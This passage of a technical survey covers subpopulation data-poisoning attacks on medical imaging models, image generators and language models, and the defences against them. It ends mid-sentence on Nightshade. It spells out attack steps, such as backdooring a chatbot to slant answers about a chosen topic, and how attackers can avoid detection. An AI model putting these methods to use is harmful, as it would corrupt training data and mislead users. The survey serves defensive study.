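*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues, 2024) tested how well an attack on one patient group can stay hidden in a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. To make the model miss pneumonia in that group, the attacker changes a share r of the group's "pneumonia" labels to "no finding" and leaves all other labels alone. At r = 0.5, the group's pneumonia cases have one false label for every correct one, which corresponds to α = 1. At r = 0.75, α is 3.

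Kulkarni and colleagues used about 18,500 of the dataset's 26,684 X-rays for training and 5,520 for testing. They attacked 17 groups, defined by sex, age band, or both, at rates from 0 to 1. They trained five models for each setting and tested them on unaltered images, including some from two other collections, CheXpert and MIMIC. Their main measure was the false negative rate, the share of pneumonia patients whom the model misses.

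To measure vulnerability, they took the group's false negative rate minus the overall rate, y, and fitted the curve

y ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−a − νr)).

A larger ν means the group falls behind the average more sharply as r rises. Because y can go below zero but the curve can't, ν is better for ranking groups than for measuring harm to patients. The table gives some of the results.

| Attacked group | Share of training data | ν, original test set | ν, CheXpert | ν, MIMIC |
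|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 56% | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Women | 44% | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Aged 0–20 | 6% | 3.85 | No children in the data | No children in the data |
| Aged 20–40 | 25% | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Aged 40–60 | 44% | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Aged 60–80 | 24% | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |

Women and people aged 40 to 60 each make up 44% of the training data, yet ν is about four times as high for women, so group size can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that male and female chests look different, whereas a 45-year-old's chest looks much like a 38-year-old's, so the model can't easily learn a false rule for the middle age band alone. Attacks on that band also showed up in overall performance, significantly changing one standard accuracy measure overall in 11 of the 12 comparisons where they significantly changed it for the band. Using two other network architectures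 changed which sex was more vulnerable, but patients under 20 were still the most vulnerable age group and those aged 40 to 60 the least. This ranking excludes the over-80s, who had too few images to judge.

Some attacks affect groups other than their target. According to slides by Kulkarni and colleagues, an attack on boys and young men also affected girls and young women, while an attack on girls and young women affected only boys and young men. In the second attack, ν for girls and young women was −0.18. That group had only 137 test images, so chance may have played a part, but the result shows that an easily named group can still be hard to attack separately.

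An early version of the study concluded that smaller groups are more vulnerable. It fitted one curve to the group's performance and another to overall performance, and defined vulnerability as the difference between their slopes. The rank correlation between vulnerability and group size was −0.87 on that measure, but +0.34 and not statistically significant on the measure in the table. The earlier correlation may partly result from how vulnerability was calculated, since an attack on a large group also changes the overall performance with which the group is compared.

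### What "undetectable" means there

Kulkarni and colleagues call these attacks undetectable because they harm the targeted group without a statistically significant change in overall performance. When the researchers raised r from 0 to 0.75 for women, the model missed significantly more women with pneumonia, but there was no significant change in overall performance or in the women's AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random woman with pneumonia above one without it. A developer who reported only AUROC could therefore have missed the harm even in an audit by sex.

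An attacker can also hide the damage by targeting a group on which the clean model does better than average, such as patients under 20. As r rose from 0.5 to 0.75, their false negative rate went from 4 percentage points below the overall rate to 5 points above it. Somewhere between those values of r, the group's rate matches the overall rate, so an audit that compares groups with each other would find nothing wrong, even though the model has become worse for these patients. An audit that compares the group's results with its earlier ones could detect the change.

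This is a narrow sense of "undetectable". With only five models per setting, a statistically insignificant difference is weak evidence that nothing changed, especially when the attacked group is nearly half of the patients. The tests also don't measure whether someone could find the false labels in the training data. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that these labels are hard to spot because medical datasets contain so many accidental errors. That is plausible for the dataset as a whole, but at r = 0.75, a radiologist who rechecked 20 "no finding" images from the attacked group might find several missed pneumonias, depending on how common the disease is there.

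### Lung scans

Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Medical AI*, attacked a model that predicts lung cancer from CT scans. An existing network converts each scan into an embedding, a list of 1,408 numbers, and a simple classifier predicts cancer from that list. The training data came from 10,299 patients in a lung cancer screening trial. The attacker flips between 0% and 100% of the cancer labels for one sex and leaves the other sex's labels unchanged.

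Zheng and colleagues measured the gap between men and women in the share of cancers that the model finds. As the attacker flipped more of the men's labels, this gap rose close to its maximum of 1, and the same happened with the women's labels. An audit by sex would easily reveal such an attack. The attack would probably lower overall accuracy too. Few people in a screening trial develop cancer within a year, so flipping labels at random mostly marks healthy people as cancer patients, and a model that learns this will raise many false alarms.

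They then trained a second network to remove information about age and sex from the embeddings. A simple classifier could tell a patient's sex with 99.4% accuracy from the original embeddings, but only 64.7% from the new ones. Without poison, cancer predictions were as accurate as before. When the attacker flipped men's labels, the gap between the sexes never exceeded 0.046.

But the model can fail even when the gap is small. If the classifier can't distinguish men from women, it can't confine the effect of the false labels to men, and those labels may make its predictions worse for everybody. In the formula, removing information about sex lowers T but may raise C. The attack then resembles an availability attack, which is bad for patients but easier to notice.

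### What the attacker gives up

The simplest trade-off is that attacking a larger group lowers overall accuracy more, which makes the attack easier to notice. Judged by overall accuracy, an attack on a very small group is about as hard to see as a targeted attack, and one on a very large group is as obvious as an availability attack. Narrow attacks may also fail outright, as when Gupta and colleagues could hardly damage the smallest annotated groups.

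The poisoning rate affects the training data more than overall accuracy. At α = 2, the attacked group is more heavily poisoned than most datasets in research on availability attacks, but the poison may still be only about 1% of the whole training set, as in many targeted attacks. Extra poison isn't always worth the risk of detection. Doubling α from 1 to 2 barely increased the damage in the large CIFAR-10 model but more than doubled it in the large film-review model. An attacker can only estimate the benefit of extra poison by testing on a surrogate model.

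Backdoor attackers face a similar choice. *Pick your Poison* (2023) measured how often backdoors were detected by a method that searches the trained model for a trigger. With five poison images in CIFAR-10, one attack had an effectiveness of 0.69 and a detection rate of 0.56. Adding more poison made detection more likely, but the detection rate rose little once the attack worked nearly every time. A subpopulation attack has no trigger for such a method to find. A targeted attack can also use correctly labelled poison, so someone who reads the labels can spot a label-flipping subpopulation attack more easily than many targeted attacks.

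Better separation reduces the damage to outsiders and makes the false label easier for the model to learn. As separation worsens, the attack goes from sparing everyone outside the group, like a targeted attack, to harming so many outsiders that it becomes a weak availability attack. But to get good separation, the attacker has to give up the choice of victim, because the best-separated groups are often clusters with no everyday description. An attacker who wants to harm a particular group, such as girls with pneumonia, has to accept whatever separation the model provides. A compact cluster can also expose the attack, because a developer who happens to cluster the training data in a similar way will find the poison gathered in one place, next to correctly labelled examples that look just like it.

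## Which defences work, and where do they fail?

Jagielski and colleagues tested four existing defences against their attack, and none worked reliably. TRIM and SEVER are meant to stop availability attacks, while activation clustering and spectral signatures look for backdoors. A fifth defence, ILTM, is the same procedure as TRIM on models of this kind, so the TRIM test covers it too.

### Dropping the points that don't fit

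TRIM assumes that a model fits poison worse than clean data. Given n training points and a guess that m of them are poison, the developer:

1. trains a model on all n points
2. calculates the loss on every point and keeps the n − m points with the lowest loss
3. retrains on those, recalculates the losses on all n points, and repeats until the selection stops changing.

SEVER filters training points by their gradients instead of their losses. Each point's gradient pulls the parameters in some direction, and SEVER finds the direction along which the gradients vary most. It removes the points whose gradients are furthest from the mean along that direction, then retrains and repeats.

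To show both defences at their best, Jagielski and colleagues gave them the exact number of poison points, m, which a real developer doesn't know. They limited both defences to five rounds. The table gives the average target damage at each poisoning rate, in percentage points, over four of the worst-hit clusters in the small face model.

| α | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
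| 1 | 19.0 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 12.3 | 17.5 |

Both defences helped on average, but the results varied widely between groups. At α = 2, TRIM cut the damage from 48 points to −2 in one group and from 31 to 6 in another, but only from 29 to 19 in a third, and in the fourth the damage rose from 24 to 26. SEVER left 17 or 18 points of damage in all four. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the groups are small. On film reviews, TRIM didn't reduce the damage to the small model at α = 2, and reduced the damage to the large one by only about 8%.

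A developer who had to guess m would probably do worse. If the guess is too low, some poison stays in. If it is too high, TRIM also drops clean points with high loss, and these often come from rare groups.

### How TRIM can make an attack worse

Jagielski and colleagues use an artificial dataset to show one way TRIM can fail. The dataset has three groups, each with 20 clean points, and the attacker adds 30 poison points to the second group. A logistic regression model trained on all the data leans towards the false label in that group, so the group's clean points have a high loss and the poison points a low one. TRIM therefore removes the clean points, and the retrained model fits the poison even more closely. SEVER fails in a similar way.

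TRIM can work even when poison outnumbers clean points in a group. In the face experiment at α = 2, all four groups had two poison points for every clean one, and TRIM still removed nearly all the damage in two of them. The result seems to depend on whether the first model predicts the clean or the poisoned labels for the group. If faces outside the group resemble its members and have correct labels, the first model may still get most of the group right despite the poison. The poison then has the higher loss, so TRIM drops the right points. If the group stands apart from other data, the majority label inside it determines the first model's predictions, and TRIM can make the attack worse. An attacker would prefer to target these well-separated groups.

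### Odd clusters and odd directions

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both examine the network's internal representations of the training data, one class at a time. Activation clustering splits each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one as suspicious. Spectral signatures finds the direction along which a class's representations vary most and removes the examples furthest out along it. Both can work well against backdoors, because images with the same trigger tend to form a small, distinct set within their class.

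Jagielski and colleagues tried each defence on the worst-hit cluster of two models.

| Data and model | α | Defence | Poison found | Training data removed | Target damage before | Target damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, small | 1 | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| UTKFace, small | 1 | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| IMDB, large | 2 | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
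| IMDB, large | 2 | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

Activation clustering found all of the roughly 40 poison points in the face data, but it removed about 1,800 images, a quarter of the training data, to do so. That loss probably caused the damage that remained, since no poison was left, and it also led to 3.8 points of collateral damage. On film reviews, spectral signatures did slightly worse than deleting 15% of the data at random, which would have removed about 15% of the poison.

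These defences probably struggle because the poison consists of real inputs. The class "male", for example, contains many natural clusters, such as bearded or older men, so a few dozen mislabelled faces may not be the most unusual group in it.

### Protecting minorities can amplify poison

A developer worried about small groups might use group robustness methods, which aim to raise a model's accuracy on the groups where it does worst. Some of these methods work without group annotations. They give more weight to training examples that are hard for the model to learn, on the theory that many come from minority groups. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens if some of those hard examples are poison.

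They studied two such methods. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a heavily regularized model, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a second model on a dataset that repeats those examples many times. GEORGE clusters an ordinary model's internal representations within each class, then trains a new model to do well on the cluster where it performs worst.

The main dataset, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. Land birds on land make up 72% of the images and water birds on land only 1.2%. The subpopulation attack added images of land birds on land mislabelled as "water bird", equal to 2% of the training set. To the model, these look like the rare water birds on land, since both have the label "water bird" and a land background.

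JTT selected 98.2% of the poison for amplification, compared with 94.6% of the real water birds on land and 4.8% of the well-represented groups. The attacked group's accuracy fell by 31.4% relative to a model trained without poison. When the researchers prevented JTT from amplifying any poison, that accuracy fell by only 0.8%, and accuracy on the worst group rose from 61.6% to 82.3%.

The size of the effect makes sense given that JTT repeated each selected example 100 times. The attack used about 100 poison points against roughly 3,500 clean images of land birds on land, so α was about 0.03. If JTT also repeated 4.8% of those clean images, the poison had about half the weight of the clean images in the second round of training, as if α were about 0.5.

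The same attack on CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair, allows a comparison with ordinary training. Blond men are the rare group, at 0.9% of the data.

| Poison as a share of training data | Fall in attacked group's accuracy, ordinary training | Fall with JTT | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy with JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 43.3% | 82.2% |
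| 0.5% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 41.1% | 83.3% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 14.1% | 45.0% | 77.9% |
| 2% | 0.3% | 46.8% | 45.6% | 48.2% |

With little poison, JTT is still clearly worth using because it nearly doubles accuracy on the worst group. At 2% poison, that benefit has almost disappeared, and the attacked group is badly harmed by poison that would have had little effect under ordinary training.

The attacks in these experiments target large groups, unlike the 2021 attacks. On Waterbirds, overall accuracy fell from 90.8% without amplification to 66.0% with it, a drop any developer would notice. The paper's most striking figure, a rise in attack success from 0% to over 97%, comes from a backdoor attack on CelebA.

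Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also analyse an attacker who flips the labels of the group that the first model classifies most confidently. With two classes, the probabilities of the true and false labels add up to 1, so the model gives the flipped labels a lower average probability than it gives the correct labels of any real group. The researchers prove that if these probabilities don't vary much within groups, a random poison point will very likely have a higher loss than a random minority example. A method that amplifies high-loss examples will therefore amplify the poison first.

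They call this an impossibility result, but it only rules out using a loss threshold to amplify the minority without also amplifying the poison. It doesn't rule out removing the poison while keeping the minority. If poison reliably has a higher loss than minority examples, a developer who knows how much poison there is could remove it by dropping the points with the highest loss, as TRIM does.

### Removing poison can remove minorities

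Removing suspected poison can also remove real examples from rare groups. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested EPIc, a defence that repeatedly drops training examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest. EPIc eliminated nearly all the poison, but it eliminated the rarest real group at a similar rate. Against the subpopulation attack on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 55.3% with EPIc and 59.1% with an ideal version that never removes under-represented examples. For a backdoor attack on a tenth of CelebA, the figures were 40.5% and 54.8%.

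EPIc seems to do less harm with more data. On the full CelebA dataset, it scored 43.6% and the ideal version 45.9%, a difference well within the variation between the three runs. Training without any defence also reached only about 45%, so most of the shortfall on blond men comes from the dataset's imbalance rather than from EPIc.

EPIc's success against the subpopulation attack is also weak evidence that the defence works. The attacked group lost only 0.2% of its accuracy under EPIc, but this kind of attack barely affected an ordinary CelebA model either. Nobody has shown that EPIc can stop the much denser attacks of 2021, in which a third or more of a small group's labels were false.

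Defences for federated learning can reduce accuracy more for minority groups than for others. Taking the median of the participants' updates instead of the average cut worst-group accuracy by 23.7 percentage points without lowering overall accuracy. Two other defences, Trimmed Mean and SparseFed, cut worst-group accuracy by more than 40 points, though the SparseFed results varied widely between runs.

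Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues then combined the two approaches, using EPIc to flag likely poison and preventing JTT from amplifying anything flagged. But getting the success rate of a backdoor attack on Waterbirds below 1% still reduced worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. If EPIc had flagged only the poison, the same combination would have kept attack success below 1% and worst-group accuracy above 80%. The two aims are therefore compatible in principle, but defenders lack a way to tell poison from rare examples.

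### What a certificate guarantees

Certified defences guarantee that a particular prediction will stay the same if the attacker changes no more than a certain number of training points, without trying to identify the poison. Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced the best-known method, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). A hash function assigns each training example to one of k partitions, based only on the example itself. The developer trains a separate model on each partition and uses the models' most common prediction.

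Adding or removing one example changes one partition, and therefore at most one vote. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, no attack can change the answer with fewer than about half of n₁ − n₂ changes. Precisely, the prediction is safe against

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

additions or removals, where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. (With more than two classes, the developer uses whichever rival gives the smallest ρ.) Suppose 34 of 50 models vote "dog", 14 vote "cat", and ties go to "cat". Then ρ = 9. Nine switched votes leave "dog" ahead by 25 to 23, but a tenth makes it 24 all.

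The certificate can never exceed k/2, so strong guarantees require many partitions, which leaves each model with little data. The table shows how many changes Levine and Feizi could certify for at least half of the test images. The last two rows are for SS-DPA, a variant that covers only changes to labels.

| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy without poison | Changes certified | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
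| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | Added or removed examples |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | Added or removed examples |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | Added or removed examples |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 | Changed labels |
| GTSRB | 400 | 95.8% | 176 | Changed labels |

The CIFAR-10 certificate is far too small to cover the strongest attacks of 2021, which added about 125 to 180 points to a training set half the size (25,000 images). Certifying a prediction against 181 added points would require at least 362 partitions, even if every model agreed, and would leave each model about 69 of those images to learn from. When Levine and Feizi used 250 partitions of 200 images each, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the certificate shrank to five changes.

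*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) adds that such methods can require a developer to train, store and query thousands of models.

### Why certificates favour common groups

DPA certificates cover removed training points as well as added ones, which limits what they can guarantee for small groups. Suppose a group has 100 clean training examples and a certificate for one of its members covers 100 changes. The prediction would then stay the same even if someone deleted the whole group from the training set, so the model must be getting its answer from other data. Such a certificate is therefore impossible for a group whose labels can be learned only from its own members.

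This agrees with the impossibility theorem that an attacker can defeat locally dependent learners with about as many poison points as the smallest group has clean ones. DPA protects a group against that much poison only if its models can predict the group's label from examples outside the group, and such models aren't locally dependent.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a more general version of this limit. They conjecture that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, no defence using N training examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones. They prove this for several simple problems. In one, there are m possible inputs, and the label of one reveals nothing about the others. A learner needs on the order of m examples, and an attacker needs to corrupt only about N/m, which is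 roughly how often each input occurs in the training set. If we replace inputs with groups, this is nearly the theorem about locally dependent learners.

The conjecture also suggests defending learners by reducing how much data they need. Wang and colleagues doubled DPA's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 by changing only the data augmentation used in training, with no loss of accuracy. But doubling it from nine still leaves it far below the size of the 2021 attacks.

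SS-DPA first learns features from all the training images without their labels, then trains each model using only the labels in its own partition. With 1,000 partitions of CIFAR-10, each model had 50 labels and was right 75.8% of the time. Models trained on 50 images without the shared features were right 23.2% of the time.

SS-DPA certificates are large enough to cover some realistic group attacks. Dividing CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into 100 clusters gives about 500 images per cluster. An attacker who relabels existing members of a cluster, as in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, would change about 250 labels at α = 1 and 333 at α = 2. SS-DPA certifies at least half of the test images against 392 label changes. But that half may not include the groups an attacker would choose, and the guarantee does not hold if the attacker can add images, as Jagielski and colleagues assume.

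Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, obtain stronger certificates by looking inside the models. DPA assumes that a single false label can flip a model's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. For a very wide network with strong regularization and two classes, the prediction for a test input t reduces to a weighted vote among the training labels,

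prediction = sign( Σ yᵢ Q(xᵢ, t) ),

where each label yᵢ is +1 or −1, and Q measures how similar the network considers training input xᵢ and t. The best attack is then simply to flip the labels that contribute most to the current answer until the sign changes. Counting those flips gives an exact certificate.

The formula also shows that similar images outside a group can protect it. If they carry much of the weight, flipping the labels of the group's own members isn't enough for an attack to succeed, but if nearly all the weight lies on those members, it is. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could still certify some test images against 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set, whereas Levine and Feizi couldn't certify any beyond 500. They also found that heavy partitioning can weaken the guarantee. In one experiment, the median certificate fell from 219 flips with ten partitions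 to 173 with 1,000. These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks and don't cover added points.

A developer who trusts most of the data can get guarantees against poisoning in one suspect group. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) treats a single rare class of eye scans as potentially poisoned. The developer first trains a model on the other classes, then retrains its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from the rare class. Guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 of the 3,000 rare-class scans in each batch had false labels. That is 20%, or α = 0.25, which is less poison than in any of the 2021 attacks.

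Certificates describe only the worst case, so splitting the data may help even where they give no guarantee. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that manipulated 10% of a small language model's preference data to change how the model writes about particular topics. For the topic "Trump", the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against an ensemble of 20. Every partition almost certainly contained poison, so the vote-counting guarantee can't explain this difference.

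### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect a model, and so also limits poison. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every step. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set of outcomes B,

P(outcome in B | D) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome in B | D′) + δ.

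Smaller values of ε and δ mean a stricter limit, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poison points grows. If δ = 0 and the model gets a prediction right in 99% of training runs, the chance of a wrong answer after R changes to the data is at most e^(Rε) × 1%. At ε = 1, this bound is below half for three poison points but not for four. Keeping it below half for 181 poison points would require an ε of about 0.02, and therefore a lot of noise.

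This simple calculation understates the robustness DP-SGD guarantees. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) tracks the effect of the noise more precisely and treats added and removed examples separately, which gives stronger guarantees. The developer still has to train many models to estimate how often each answer occurs, and the noise can lower accuracy.

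The theorem does not apply to differential privacy, which violates local dependence by preventing any small set of labels from determining the answer. Differential privacy therefore has the same drawback as DPA. If adding 100 false labels to a group does not change a model's predictions, adding 100 true ones will not either when nothing else in the data supports them. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues cite earlier research that found such a conflict between privacy and fairness.

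### Information the attacker can't write

The theorem also assumes that the learner has no information beyond the training labels. If all members of a group really have the same label, one trusted example is enough to break a tie between true and false labels.

Such examples could come from the annotated validation set that Jagielski and colleagues suggest but don't test. Some backdoor defences already use a small clean set, typically 10 to 1,000 examples. If the set is a random sample, it will contain at most about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the data. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues therefore expect such defences to discard real minority examples, and propose balancing the clean set by group. They haven't tested this either, and warn that it can be hard to collect enough minority examples and to be sure that none are poisoned.

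How the developer uses the validation set also matters. In the JTT experiments, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues used one with group annotations to choose when to stop training, but the attack still worked because every candidate model had learned from the same poison. Validation data can reveal that a model performs poorly on a group, but someone then has to find and correct the poisoned labels. The spam-filter defence RONI, which tests each training example's effect on accuracy, could in principle find them if it measured accuracy on the group. It would probably have to test examples in batches, because removing one poison point out of 180 barely changes that accuracy.

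Text can serve as another outside source of information, since poisoned images can't change text embeddings. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) combines these embeddings with a few labelled examples. With three poison points, it certified 96% accuracy on a small image benchmark, a relative improvement of 60% over DPA. One version also covers an attacker who must harm many test inputs with a single set of poison, as a subpopulation attacker does. The published comparison used far less poison than the 2021 attacks.

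A developer who doesn't know which group to check could search for weak groups automatically. JTT and GEORGE already do something like this and are very good at finding poison, but they fail as defences because they amplify whatever they find. A person could review the selected examples instead. In the subpopulation experiment on Waterbirds, JTT selected about 440 of 4,900 images, including roughly 96 poisoned ones, which was nearly all the poison. Someone who can tell a land bird from a water bird could check them in an hour or so. The theorem doesn't rule this out because the reviewer supplies new labels. Manual review is less practical for larger datasets, since JTT selected nearly 19,000 CelebA images in a comparable backdoor experiment. It also depends on the first model misclassifying the poison, which becomes less likely when poison outnumbers clean examples in the group.

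Records of where each example came from could also break the tie. If most of the examples with one label come from a few new accounts or a recently sold domain, a developer has a reason beyond the labels to distrust them. Provenance could strengthen certificates too. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends DPA's argument to any object whose partition doesn't depend on other objects. A developer could therefore treat all the data from one source as a single object. An attacker who inserted 181 poison points through one account would then control one vote instead of up to 181, although an attacker with 181 accounts would be no worse off. None of these papers tests provenance against a subpopulation attack.

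## Does the same middle ground exist for language models, image generators and recommenders?

Attackers can also poison these systems group by group, but the definition of target damage has to change. A chatbot's answer usually has no single correct label to compare it with. Someone has to decide which behaviour the attacker wants and score each response for it. Let s be 1 if a response shows that behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then

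target damage = E[ s(poisoned model's response to x) − s(clean model's response to x) | F(x) = 1 ].

In these systems, the filter function F selects prompts on a topic, prompts that mention a concept, or a set of users. Collateral damage is the change in behaviour on all other prompts or users, which researchers often measure with a general benchmark.

The measured damage depends on the scoring rule. An answer about a politician's health plan can be critical because the model was poisoned or because the plan has problems, and a clean model's answer may be critical too. Researchers often use another AI model to score the answers, which adds its own errors.

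Topics also lack clear boundaries. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) measured this in a collection of 600 million captioned images. The word "neon" accounts for 0.024% of the images, but neon and related concepts together account for 0.93%. The poisoning rate α for an attack on "neon" therefore differs by a factor of 39, depending on whether the group includes those related concepts. For "anime", including related concepts makes little difference, raising the share from 0.027% to 0.036%.

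### Steering what a chatbot writes about one topic

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, made a model behave as if a hidden instruction followed every prompt on a chosen topic. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker picks a topic and an instruction, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively."
2. ChatGPT writes many different questions about the topic.
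3. Another language model answers each question with the instruction attached.
4. The attacker deletes the instruction and adds the questions and slanted answers to the data on which a developer will fine-tune a model.

The attacked model was Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on 52,000 question-answer pairs. The attacker replaced 520 of the pairs, or 1%. Yan, Yadav and colleagues then asked the model 200 new questions about each topic, worded differently from those in the poisoned data, and had ChatGPT rate the answers.

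| Topic | Negative answers, clean model | Negative answers, clean model with the instruction in the prompt | Negative answers, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 32% |

The poisoned models' answers were more slanted than those of the clean model when it was openly given the instruction. On general questions, the poisoned models scored between 5.0 and 5.2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 5.1 for the clean one. Answers on neighbouring topics barely changed. In another experiment, the attack made the model insert a useless line of code into 39.6% of its Python programs, but only 3.0% of its Java programs.

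With 26 poisoned examples, 26% of the answers about Biden were negative. The share rose to 40% with 52 examples, and using 520 added only a few points, probably because some of the test questions ask for plain facts or for Biden's achievements, which leaves little room for a negative answer.

Yan, Yadav and colleagues call this a backdoor attack, but say in a footnote that it is, strictly speaking, targeted poisoning. By the definitions used here, it is a subpopulation attack because the "trigger scenario" is a set of ordinary prompts that share a topic.

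The best defence tested was to have ChatGPT rate the quality of each training example and drop the poorly rated ones. This removed most of the poison in most cases, because a slanted answer often doesn't quite fit its question. Telling the poisoned model to avoid bias had almost no effect on the slant.

Fine-tuning data is small enough for a developer to check in this way, but pretraining data, the huge mass of web text a model first learns from, isn't. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One of their attacks used no trigger and aimed to make the model favour one product over another, or make a false comparison, when answering questions it hadn't seen. The effect survived the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, after which a model with 7 billion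 parameters stated that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

### Medical misinformation and the benchmarks that missed it

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of topic poisoning, simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular training dataset. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%. The attack used 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate.

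Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works. Clinicians judged whether passages were harmful without knowing which model had written them. The damage may not have shown up in the benchmarks for the same reason that an attack on a small group doesn't show up in overall accuracy.

The team also built a checker that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. That figure doesn't include false alarms, which also affect whether doctors can rely on such a tool.

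General benchmarks can also overstate collateral damage. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a model on false statements about capital cities and tested it on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions in many subjects. Its score fell by 4.4 percentage points, but an identical model trained on true statements in the same format lost almost as much, and the 0.3-point difference was well within chance. Nearly all of the apparent damage came from the extra training rather than its false content, so the right baseline is a model with the same amount of truthful training.

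### Passing the question and failing the task

A benchmark can also miss poison because of how its questions are framed. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements for each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of cases. They then asked each model yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was among four listed cities, and used a fixed rule to turn seven such answers into a choice among eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for truthfully trained models.

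One model, Gemma-2-9B, lost 26.4 points of accuracy in this game, but its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points, so the poison must also have led to other wrong choices. A score that counts only the attacker's chosen answer would miss more than half of this damage.

The same study tested real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages of these posts, mixed with neutral text, and asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

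| Training text | Answers that claim arson arrests |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected versions of the posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Thirteen of the 15 false answers responded to prompts that never mention arson, so the poison affected the whole topic of the fires and not just questions about who started them. Only seven gave the number 183, so an auditor who searched for that number would have missed the other eight.

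Tian and Rizoiu also varied the number and the wording separately. Passages with the correct number, 24, but the words "arrests for arson" produced the false claim in seven of 12 answers, while passages with the wrong number but accurate wording never produced it. A fact-checker who verifies only figures would therefore miss the more harmful passages. The samples are small and come from a single model. Results for the original posts ranged from two to eight false answers out of 12, depending on the training run. The posts also made up 1.76% of the training text, a far larger share than the poison in the pretraining attacks.

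### One concept in an image generator

Shan and colleagues attacked single concepts in text-to-image models. For instance, an attacker might want a model to draw a cat whenever a prompt contains the word "dog". They started from the observation that even a huge dataset contains relatively few images of any one concept. In the collection they studied, more than 92% of concepts each appear with less than 0.04% of the images.

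In the simplest version of the attack, which is close to label flipping, the attacker pairs captions about dogs with pictures of cats. Shan and colleagues trained a model from scratch on a million captioned images, with an average of 2,260 clean images related to each attacked concept. The model drew the wrong thing 77% of the time with 500 poison images and 92% of the time with 1,000. These amounts correspond to α of about 0.2 and 0.4.

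They also attacked existing models, including Stable Diffusion XL, while a developer updated them with 100,000 new images. These models had already been trained on an average of 986,000 clean images related to each concept, yet 750 poison images were enough for 85% success. Comparing those two numbers makes the attack look more efficient than it is. If concepts were as common in the update as in the original data, the update contained only about 160 clean images per concept, and the poison outnumbered them by more than four to one. The poison still had to override the models' earlier training, but there were few new clean images to counteract it.

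Cats with dog captions are easy to spot, so Shan and colleagues developed Nightshade, which hides the mismatch. The attacker generates a typical picture of a cat, xᵃ, and takes a real photograph of a dog, x, with a matching caption. The attacker then looks for a small change δ that minimizes

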